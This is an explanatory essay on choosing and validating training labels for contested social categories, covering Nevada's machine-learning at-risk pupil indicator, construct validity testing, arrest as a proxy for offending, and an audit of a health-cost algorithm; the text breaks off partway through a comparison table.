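# Who counts as a positive example when the training label is a contested social category

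## What a positive example is and where its definition comes from

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Hospitals use classifiers to find patients who need extra care, lenders to find applicants who may not repay, and schools to find pupils who may drop out. For most of these systems, developers collect past cases, attach to each the answer they take to be right, and run a learning procedure that finds a rule for reproducing those answers, rather than writing the rule themselves. This is called supervised learning, and the attached answer is called the label. When the program looks for a single category, a positive example is a training case that someone has marked as belonging to it.

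Someone has to decide which cases count as positive before a model can learn from them, and much depends on that decision. Sometimes it is easy, as when deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. It is harder to decide who counts as a "high-need patient", "gang member" or "struggling student", because informed people disagree about where these categories end, and the records that might supply the labels were usually kept for other purposes.

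### From records to decisions

A program receives each case as a set of features, x, which are recorded facts such as grades or absences. The label Y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) start with a single feature, using the number of rings on the shell of an abalone, a sea snail, to guess its sex. They count the males and females with each number of rings and guess whichever sex is more common. The resulting rule guesses "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. It is often wrong because the counts of males and females are close for most ring numbers, but no other rule based on rings alone makes fewer mistakes.

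With seventy features, hardly any two cases match and tallying breaks down. The learning procedure instead estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that a case with features x has a positive label. That estimate, or some number that moves with it, is the score. A score is not yet a decision, so someone has to set a threshold beyond which the program flags the case. (The resulting prediction is a different thing from the label, although Hardt and Recht use the word for both.)

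The flag can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flagged case whose label is 0, and a false negative is an unflagged case whose label is 1. In a school, as *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out, a high rate of false negatives can mean many pupils who need help and whom the model passed over. A more generous threshold catches more of them and also flags more pupils who were fine. If correct decisions cost nothing, Hardt and Recht's general rule for the best threshold reduces to flagging a case when

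P(Y = 1 | x) ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. A school that thinks missing a pupil is four times as bad as tutoring one needlessly should flag everyone at or above 1/5, or 20 per cent. The four-to-one ratio is the school's own judgement, and no amount of training data will supply it.

### The category people mean and the label they have

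So far we have discussed Y, the recorded label. The school cares about whether a pupil is struggling, but no database has a column for that. In the usual notation, Y* is the construct, the category people mean, and Y is the proxy label, the recorded quantity that stands in for it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *Ground(less) Truth*: re-arrest stands in for reoffending, a supervisor's reviews for job performance, and the cost of care for medical need. They divide building a predictive tool into a measurement step, in which developers decide how to infer the construct from the records, and a prediction step, in which they train a model to reproduce the result. They argue that every tool has a measurement step, even if its developers don't notice it, because choosing a column as the target assumes something about how that column relates to Y*.

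Training can only use what the data contain, so it estimates P(Y = 1 | x) and not P(Y* = 1 | x). Ordinary probability connects the two:

P(Y = 1 | x) = a(x) · P(Y* = 1 | x) + b(x) · [1 − P(Y* = 1 | x)]

Here a(x) is the chance that a case that really belongs to the category is labeled positive, and b(x) is the chance that a case outside it is. If a and b are the same for everyone and a is larger than b, the score is inaccurate as a probability but still ranks people correctly. If a and b vary between groups of people, the ranking can be wrong too.

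Suppose, using invented numbers, that two pupils are each 50 per cent likely to be struggling, and that the label is failure to graduate on time. The first pupil's school has no tutors, and 40 per cent of its struggling pupils fail to graduate on time. The second pupil's school has tutors, whose help reduces that figure to 10 per cent. At both schools, 5 per cent of pupils who are not struggling also fail to graduate on time. The pupils' scores are therefore 22.5 per cent and 7.5 per cent. With the 20 per cent threshold, the program flags only the first pupil, although both are equally likely to be struggling and both scores are accurate for the label.

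Specification error is the gap between the intended target, Y*, and the training label, Y, and it exists before training starts. Optimization error arises later, in fitting or pursuing the label. For example, there may be too few cases, the model may be too simple for the pattern or fit the training cases but fail on new ones, or a school may improve the recorded figure without helping anybody. Developers usually test a classifier for fitting errors by running it on cases held back from training and counting how often its predictions disagree with Y. Because this test still relies on Y, Guerdan and colleagues argue that strong results on held-back data are not enough to claim valid predictions of Y*. Among other checks, they recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns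 remain, which are often about the label itself.

Part of the difficulty is that a developer can always choose a different proxy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the common practice of picking one reasonable proxy and treating it as if it were Y*, and warns that the resulting evaluation can depend heavily on that choice.

### "Struggling student" becomes a column

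In 2022 Nevada began to implement a school funding formula that directs extra money to pupils who need extra support. Nevada was the first state to use machine learning to identify some of those pupils, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state's Commission on School Funding.

The aim did not specify who these pupils were. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 387.1211* (2022), an "at-risk pupil" was one eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, unless the State Board of Education prescribed another measure. *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, an article by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, puts their number at 271,618, over half of all pupils in the state's public schools. That count leaves out pupils already funded under another heading. Legislators have since rewritten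 *NRS 387.1211* to cover the fifth of pupils most in need of additional help to graduate. Once the definition was based on that need, the count fell to about 63,000. Most of the pupils who dropped out of the category did so because the definition had changed.

Even "need for the sake of graduating" can refer either to the pupils most likely to fail or to those whom help would benefit most. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that institutions have often targeted help by predicted risk where rules based on the effect of treatment may be preferable. They cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's dropout warning system had little or no effect on student success.

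Nevada's schools already kept their data in a system run by a company, Infinite Campus, whose model uses about 70 features for each pupil, covering academic performance, attendance, behaviour, and home and economic stability. The model learns to predict on-time graduation from earlier cohorts, so its positive examples are former pupils who did not graduate with their class. These include capable pupils who lost a year to illness, but not pupils who graduated on time barely able to write an essay. Pupils who graduated on time only because a tutor helped them are also negative examples, although a school may well want to know who would fail without help. Guerdan and colleagues call this problem intervention effects.

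Data scientists normally start with the data they have and work towards the concept they want to predict. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that the interviewees made do with existing data when building their targets, often swapping one candidate outcome for another when the first proved hard to predict.

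The phrase "with one's cohort" sets a deadline for the outcome, and the state must also choose a day to read the score, which can change daily. Nevada reads it on or around 1 October and uses the count for the next year's budget, so if a family loses its home in November, the count doesn't reflect it until the following autumn. Reading the score earlier leaves more time to help students but is less accurate. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes this trade-off for university courses and notes that many studies report how well they identify students at the end of the course, when a warning is of little practical use.

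Scores run from 50 to 150, with lower scores meaning higher risk. Nevada set its cut-off at the lowest fifth, which turned out to be pupils scoring 72 or below. Charlie Kratsch, the founder of Infinite Campus, told Education Week (2024) that his company was not qualified to recommend where a state should draw that line, but Nevada used the company's percentiles to draw it. At the time, a district received $3,137 for each pupil at or below the cut-off.

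Setting the threshold at the lowest fifth fixes the share of pupils whose scores can be low enough to count as at risk, without weighing false positives against false negatives. The lowest fifth would still be at risk if every child in Nevada did better next year, and the group would not grow if thousands did worse. The state's Commission on School Funding (2026) voted in March 2024 to remove the quintile from the definition, but the quintile was still in the law in May 2026.

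Some pupils fit the definition badly. A low-scoring pupil who is also an English learner or has a disability is funded under that category instead, so the state leaves them out of the at-risk count. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2023/24, 21 per cent of pupils with at-risk scores were English learners and 20 per cent had a special education plan. Of the 63,047 pupils counted in 2022/23, 10,428 had left Nevada's public schools a year later, some by graduating. A pupil who moved to Utah may have no graduation outcome in Nevada's data. A developer can drop such a pupil from the training set, count them as a non-graduate, or try to trace them, and each choice gives a slightly different set of positive examples. The company treats the details of its model as proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check which choice it made.

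The resulting label is a yes-or-no column, and the rule that fills it is the operational definition of a struggling student. Students are marked "yes" if they have a score in the lowest fifth on 1 October, attend a public school, and are not in a higher-funded category.

### Hard to observe, noisy, or disputed

People who criticise a label often run together three complaints that call for different remedies.

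A category may be hard to observe even when its meaning is clear. Most people would agree on what it means to say that a particular pupil would have failed without tutoring, but no one can observe the same pupil both with and without it. Experiments and better data can narrow the uncertainty.

Records may also be noisy, as when someone enters the wrong code for an observable fact or two teachers judge the same behaviour differently. In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of a measure, and construct validity is whether it captures the right thing. Nevada's figures show how hard it can be to tell noise from change. Between 2022/23 and 2023/24, 27 per cent of at-risk pupils lost the designation because their score had changed, and newcomers equal to 30 per cent of the original group gained it for the same reason. Tanner and colleagues calculate that the figures would have been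 12 and 9 per cent if the state had used automatic eligibility for school lunches through family assistance programmes. Some of the turnover in the actual designations may be noise, and some may be pupils who really did recover. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* takes the second view and objects that children lose the money just as it starts to work. With a relative cut-off, a pupil can also cross the line because other pupils' scores changed.

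In Nevada, the category "at-risk" is contested. Educate Nevada Now writes that no one disputes that the model finds pupils in need, but it objects that the model finds only some of them. Its example is a homeless pupil who does not qualify because their principal has worked hard to keep them on track. The group considers economic disadvantage reason enough to count a child, and most other states also define "at-risk" mainly by family poverty, according to minutes published by the Nevada Department of Education (2026). Tanner and colleagues reply, in effect, that an indicator tied to graduation will target graduation better than a broad demographic one. That is surely right, but it helps only those who already agree that graduation is the goal, so both sides could accept every number in the report and still disagree about which pupils to count.

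The same distinction applies to the model's predictions. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald raised the case of a girl with the same academic and behavioural troubles as a male classmate, whom the system might rate at lower risk simply because girls tend to have better outcomes. The lower score may accurately forecast Y, but graduation records cannot show whether she needs less help, which is a question about Y*. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) rejects dropout prediction altogether, arguing that it continues an old stigma against the "dropout" no matter how accurate the system is.

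In the equation above, noise pulls a below 1 and pushes b above 0. When the construct is unobservable, nobody can measure a and b directly. A contested category has no single Y* to put into the equation, so the size of the specification error depends on which rival definition is used, and cleaner records don't reduce it.

### Where the views part

Researchers, practitioners and critics have responded to contested labels in four main ways. Some treat the label as a measurement, and want its makers to state what it is meant to measure and formally test whether it does. Auditors compare the label with better records, where these exist, and look for groups that the proxy serves badly. Many practitioners accept a workable proxy because a flawed label may still support better decisions than the alternatives. Others hold that the definition is a political choice, and that the people it affects should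 have a say in it.

The disagreement is partly over principle and partly over facts that can be checked. One factual question is whether definitions of a positive case widen over time. Another is what a classifier learns when its positive examples were a loose collection to begin with, such as people who had merely been in contact with a known member of a group. It can also be checked whether testing, more data or human review later reveals a bad label, and whether language models, which can take a definition in ordinary words, apply the one they receive.

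## Testing a label as a measurement

Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone trained a classifier on school records. Nobody can observe traits such as anxiety and intelligence directly, so they needed a way to tell whether a questionnaire measured the trait or something else. They came to treat "this score measures anxiety" as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, and tested it by checking its predictions about other facts. People who see a label as a measurement want to treat "failing to graduate on time measures struggling" and "arrest measures offending" the same way.

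### Checking a measure without a perfect yardstick

A puzzle with blocks is useful to an employer choosing among applicants if it predicts how well they later do the job. Job performance is then the criterion, the outcome against which the employer checks the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case in which no available criterion is fully adequate. In its example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so when the dot counting and the rating disagree, the psychologist has no particular reason to favor the rating.

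Their solution was to look at many relationships at once. The theory around a construct, which they call a nomological network, links it to observable facts and to other constructs, and scores on a good measure should show the relationships the theory predicts. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly students think under painful electric shocks, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does.

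Whether a test measures a trait is always a matter of degree. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl would tentatively estimate that at least 36 per cent is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36 and 84 per cent.

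Nevada's graduation label could be checked in the same way. If not graduating measures struggling, pupils who don't graduate should tend to read badly and worry their teachers. If they mostly turned out to be pupils whose families had moved, the label would be measuring moves.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two measures can also agree for the wrong reason. A teacher who finds a pupil annoying may mark the pupil down on everything, so the marks will correlate even if they are supposed to measure different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treat every score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a table.

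Suppose a school wants to use teachers' ratings of which pupils are struggling as a training label. It asks teachers to rate each pupil on two traits, struggling and disruptiveness, and has an outside observer rate the same pupils on both. The correlations below are invented.

| | Struggling (teacher) | Disruptive (teacher) | Struggling (observer) | Disruptive (observer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling (teacher) | (0.85) | | | |
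| Disruptive (teacher) | 0.65 | (0.88) | | |
| Struggling (observer) | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.82) | |
| Disruptive (observer) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well a rater's scores agree with that rater's scores on another day. Teachers' and observers' ratings correlate at 0.40 on who is struggling and 0.45 on who is disruptive. This agreement between different methods is called convergent validity. Both correlations are well above zero and higher than those between ratings that share neither a trait nor a rater, which are 0.25 and 0.22.

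Campbell and Fiske also want a measure to agree more with another measure of the same trait than with a different trait measured in the same way. Here the label fails. A teacher's view of who is struggling correlates at 0.65 with the same teacher's view of who is disruptive, and only at 0.40 with the observer's view of who is struggling. The label lacks discriminant validity, because it does not stay separate enough from something it was never meant to measure. A classifier could reproduce these ratings almost perfectly on held-back pupils and still send the tutors to the noisy ones. (With three or more traits, the school could also check whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method it uses.)

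Real tables can look much worse than this. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured children's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school using classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two methods' measurements of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

The approach has never become routine, even in psychology. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that the more elaborate statistical versions of the table often fail to converge on a solution, and that specialists disagree about which version to fit.

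### Questions to ask of a label

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to machine learning. They argue that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it, and that developers could have found some of these mismatches beforehand by testing their assumptions. One of their main cases is COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American defendants a risk score from one to ten. Its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", so it uses re-arrest as the label for the construct of reoffending.

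Content validity concerns whether the label covers the whole construct and nothing else. Arrest, used as a label for offending, fails on both counts because many crimes go unsolved and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. Seeing this takes a clear definition of the construct rather than any computation, but that definition is harder to give when people dispute what the construct means.

Re-arrest has convergent validity if it agrees with other good measures of offending, such as victims' reports or what people admit to in confidential surveys. Jacobs and Wallach's example comes from schools, where "value-added" models rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One model gave a low score to Sarah Wysocki, whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought she was excellent. Such a disagreement doesn't settle who is right, but someone should explain it before acting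 on the score. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is a failure of reliability.

A test of discriminant validity checks whether re-arrest correlates with something that should be separate from offending, such as the number of police patrolling a neighbourhood. Some correlation may be legitimate, because different constructs can be related in the world. A correlation stronger than that relationship would justify suggests that the label is also measuring something else. For example, health costs used as a measure of health needs also reflect access to care.

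Labels that come from text are especially prone to this problem. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurement by renaming" for turning documents into lists of numbers, computing the distance between them and calling the result "novelty" or "creativity". If most of the numbers reflect a document's topic, a document on an unusual subject will look novel even if its ideas are routine. Among other checks, the paper recommends collecting documents that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the concept being measured, and seeing whether the measure ranks them sensibly.

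A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other facts that are related to the construct and that developers did not build into it. If re-arrest measures offending, for example, areas with more re-arrests for burglary should also have more insurance claims for burglary. This is different from accuracy on held-back cases, because a model could predict re-arrest perfectly even if re-arrests were unrelated to insurance claims.

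Consequential validity is about what happens once people use the measure. For example, police might send more patrols to the places where high-scoring people live and make more arrests there, which would produce more positive examples for the next model. Jacobs and Wallach report that value-added scores led some schools to manipulate their results and teachers to teach to the test. Calling this a kind of validity is debatable, because a measurement can be correct and still have bad consequences. A ruler can correctly measure a wheelchair user's standing height, but a kitchen counter built for that height may be out of their reach. Still, Jacobs and Wallach have a point that measures can change what they measure, and then the label no longer means what it did when it was first checked.

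Their full list also includes face validity (whether the results look plausible at all) and hypothesis validity (whether the results support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct).

### Arrest as a measure of offending

Many people who evaluate risk tools accept that arrests for drug and traffic offences depend heavily on where police look, so they use arrests for violent crime instead, where police have less discretion. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that in arrest records, and several studies found that police arrested Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones. Violent arrests, at least, therefore seemed not to exaggerate Black people's share of offending.

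Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested the assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. More than three quarters were simple assaults. For each type of crime and each police agency, they calculated the share of incidents that ended in an arrest.

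That share is a rough estimate of a(x) in the earlier equation, the chance that a case which really belongs to the category gets a positive label. It varied widely by type of offence and by place. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and forcible rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Most of that gap came from geography, because agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and that people in Black communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate with police.

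So the label partly measures where an offence happens. Two people who commit the same robbery in different towns can have quite different chances of becoming positive examples. The direction of the bias also depends on the offence, since earlier research finds that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A label such as "any arrest within two years" combines these biases, and a single correction for race is unlikely to remove both.

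When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to isolate the role of the offender's race, the sign of the result depended on which crimes they included. They take this as evidence that simple models of the "effect" of race, including many in earlier studies, are misspecified. The evidence that arrest rates vary between offences is stronger, and that variation matters for risk tools whatever role race plays. If police seldom make an arrest for some type of crime, a tool trained on arrests will rate the people who commit it as low risk. Fogliato and colleagues mention sex offenders as a group whose risk such a tool could severely underestimate.

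### Five sources of bias in the target

Arrest is a poor measure of offending partly because police miss offences. A court's decisions can also distort the label. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five sources of what they call target variable bias.

*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the construct and its proxy, such as the difference between offending and arrest. It can arise in any task, including one where people simply label comments as toxic. The other four arise only if the decision the model informs also affects the outcome.

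*Intervention effects* occur when a past decision changed the outcome, as with the pupils who graduated only because a tutor helped them. A treatment programme that keeps a defendant out of trouble distorts court records in the same way.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist for only some cases. Courts learn whether defendants would be re-arrested on bail only by releasing them, so the defendants they keep in jail have no label.

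*Selection bias* means that past decisions depended on the features of the case, so some groups are over- or under-represented in the labeled data. If judges rarely released young men with previous convictions, the model has few examples of them to learn from.

*Confounding* occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a judge releases defendants whose families come to court, and those families also help them stay out of trouble. A model trained on the released defendants has no record of the families, so it underestimates the risk for defendants who look the same in the data but lack that support.

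A better measure of offending would fix only the first problem. Even a court that knew of every crime in the city would not know what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. The problem of selective labels is worst when there is also selection bias, because the jailed defendants then differ from those the court released. Statistical methods for estimating what would have happened under another decision can help, but Guerdan and colleagues warn that they cannot fully solve the problem if there is confounding.

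One recommended check is outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model on one proxy and test it on several others that experts also consider reasonable. For example, they might train a model on re-arrest and test it on missed court dates. Good results on all of these proxies are encouraging, but the model may still be predicting something it shouldn't.

### Testing what a model predicts

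*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns that last question into a statistical test. The test compares how well a finished model predicts two kinds of outcome, called permissible and impermissible proxies, and needs no data on Y*. A permissible proxy is a reasonable stand-in for the construct, such as first-year grades for success at law school. An impermissible proxy is something the model should not predict, such as an applicant's race or, for a tool that diagnoses depression, chronic pain. The procedure has four steps.

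1. For each outcome separately, fit a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose. This is calibration.
2. On fresh cases, compute a loss for each outcome, which is a penalty that grows as the calibrated probability gets further from what happened.
3. Compare the losses case by case. With several permissible proxies, rank all the losses for each person and take the average rank of the impermissible one.
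4. Calculate how likely so favourable a result would be if the model predicted the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible one.

Write L(Y) for the loss on outcome Y, E for the average over the population, and Ỹ for the impermissible proxy. Loss discriminance holds when

E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every permissible proxy Yⱼ.

The condition is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy worse than every permissible one. The test starts by assuming the opposite and returns "discriminant" only if the data count strongly against that assumption. This result is evidence that the condition holds for the one impermissible proxy tested, but not for others, and it doesn't show whether the permissible proxies are any good. An "indiscriminant" result is inconclusive, because the model may not meet the condition or the sample may be too small to show that it does.

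The first trial uses American law school data. The model uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. Final grades and passing the bar exam serve as further permissible proxies. The model passes the test for gender, which is the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of applicants and the best-predicted for only 2.4 per cent. It fails the test for race, which is the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of applicants. A second version, trained specifically to hide race, also fails the test for race.

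The race results are hard to interpret, however, because 93 per cent of applicants in these data are White, while first-year grades split evenly around the median. After calibration, a score that contains no information becomes a constant, 0.93 for being White and 0.50 for above-median grades. With the usual logarithmic loss, its average penalty is about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it seems to predict race better. Calibration puts the probabilities on a common scale but does not make a lopsided outcome as hard to guess as an even one. The paper's result for family income seems to have the same problem. The model can barely tell high-income applicants from the rest, yet it has a lower loss on income than on grades for 92 per cent of applicants, and about 92 per cent of applicants are not in the high-income group. A useless score can also pass the test because the permissible outcome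 is the lopsided one. Comparing each loss with the loss from always guessing the average would remove most of the problem.

The concern about race remains because the AUC also supports it. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it does not depend on how common the positives are. For the ordinary law school model, it is 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The result for the version trained to hide race is much weaker evidence, because that model's scores correlate at only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.16 with first-year grades.

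The second trial applies the test to COMPAS scores, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and being under 25 and being Black as the impermissible ones. The AUCs are close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. The model fails for age, although lopsidedness may again play a part, since even among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only a third were under 25 while nearly three quarters were re-arrested. It narrowly fails for race, where the p-value (the probability calculated in step 4) is 0.0255 and the threshold, corrected for two comparisons, is 0.025. The paper's appendix gives a p-value near zero for the same comparison, which would be a clear pass, so neither figure deserves much weight. A pass would still not answer Fogliato and colleagues' objection, because a model can predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race even if re-arrest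 is a bad measure of offending.

### When people write the labels

Some labels come from people who read each case and decide whether it is positive. Developers often ask several annotators, take the majority answer and treat disagreement as random noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply measurement theory to the annotators instead. They start from the standard idea that an observed answer is a true value plus an error, and split the error into three parts:

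error = difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + noise of the moment.

Annotators' labels may differ because a sentence is ambiguous, because one annotator is consistently strict, or because a tired one makes slips. A measurement model can account for these effects and also allow the truth to vary, by adding a term for each annotator's settled reading of each item. Two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, each giving the same answer every time, and more careful work by either won't bring their answers together.

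Their trial uses 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same four judged all the answers and reasons without knowing whose they were. The odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items when the consensus was the standard, but about a third lower when the standard was what annotators themselves later accepted. So people tended to stand by their readings of the sentences they disagreed on. The researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of answers, which makes the ninefold figure less impressive than it looks.

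Chew and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a task has one shared truth. If items account for most of the variation in which answers people accept, there probably is one. If most of the variation comes from the annotators who wrote the answers and from particular pairs who accept each other's answers, there may be several. They conclude that their data fit the second description better, but the evidence is less clear, because the variance was 0.94 for items, 0.02 for the annotators who wrote the answers and 0.23 for pairs. The largest component, 1.16, was how strict people were as judges. There were also only four annotators, which is very few for estimating differences between people. The method seems more useful than this result, especially for a label such as "hate speech", where a developer would want to know whether to write better instructions or to stop expecting one answer.

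### A second indicator with the same fault

Most of these tests compare a label with another measure, and critics can fairly ask why anyone should trust that measure. Cronbach and Meehl admit that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate, the result doesn't show whether the fault lies in one of the tests or in the construct. Agreement can be even more misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests, and that this correlation would give "a false sense of security".

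A high correlation between two indicators of offending can be misleading, because they may share the same errors. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in an indicator comes from offending, 40 per cent from the intensity of policing and 30 per cent from noise, and that these three are unrelated. A second indicator with the same make-up, perhaps reconviction, which usually requires an arrest first, will correlate with it at 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. An indicator equally tied to offending, but with different sources of error, will correlate with it at only 0.30. Reconviction is the worse check despite its higher correlation, because the extra 0.40 comes from policing.

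Campbell and Fiske's table is a partial defence against faults that raters share. If the outside observer in the school had read the teachers' notes beforehand, the two raters would agree more about who is struggling, but one rater's judgements of struggling would also correlate more with the other's judgements of disruption. The gap between that agreement and those correlations would still be informative if the shared fault affected all the traits alike, but not if both raters had picked up the same mistaken idea of what a struggling pupil looks like. Chew and colleagues similarly concede that annotators may agree consistently because they have the same training or use the same shortcut.

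The better remedy is to look for indicators whose faults have different causes, though Campbell and Fiske say that such independence is a matter of degree. Police incident reports include crimes that never led to an arrest, which is how Fogliato and colleagues could find faults in arrest data. The reports still omit crimes that nobody reported, so the arrest rates in the study are probably too high, and the researchers say that these records alone cannot correct the label. Victim surveys cover many unreported crimes, but victims forget things and cannot always identify the offender.

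Checking a new measure against an imperfect one can even lead to a measure that is better than the original. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent, and fitted the laws of physics so well that nobody now rejects a reading because the water feels warmer. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. It required a great deal of theory and many different kinds of observation, and few training labels have much of either to support them.

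The objection therefore weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. When two indicators share a fault, their agreement proves little, but if the same crime is more likely to lead to arrest in some towns than in others, arrests cannot measure offending equally well in all of them. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test when someone is deciding whether to use it. Until evidence supports the test, they would treat its results only as suggestions for other evidence to confirm, never as the basis for a final decision.

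## Auditing the choice of label in health, credit and benefits

Cronbach and Meehl wanted a web of evidence before anyone relied on a measure, but auditors look for a single record that is closer to the construct than the label is. They then check whether people from different groups with the same model score look the same on that record. If one group looks consistently worse, the label is probably at fault, and retraining the model on a better label may fix the problem. This fault, called label-choice bias, occurs when a model predicts a proxy that departs from the construct more for some groups than for others.

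### Equal costs, unequal illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, together with their insurance claims and medical records. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured.

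The product uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care will cost in the following year. Cost is the label, standing in for the intended construct, need for care. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolment.

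The product did well at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A test for bias that compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost none.

The researchers then compared patients' scores with how ill they were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements showed that Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

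Black and White patients could have equal costs but unequal illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, the difference was $1,801 a year. As an invented example, suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. A better-fitting model would not close this gap, because the error comes from how the target was specified rather than from optimization.

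Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may have no transport or be unable to take time off work, and many Black patients distrust the health system, some with good historical reason. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Less of the spending on Black patients also went to specialists and planned surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

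To show the size of the gap, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No model could be expected to achieve this increase, although people often quote it as the effect of fixing the algorithm. The simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and it never brings in a sicker White patient from below the 97th percentile.

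### Three labels for the same patients

A more realistic estimate comes from three models that the researchers trained themselves. The models used the same patients and method, excluded race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3 per cent.

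| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
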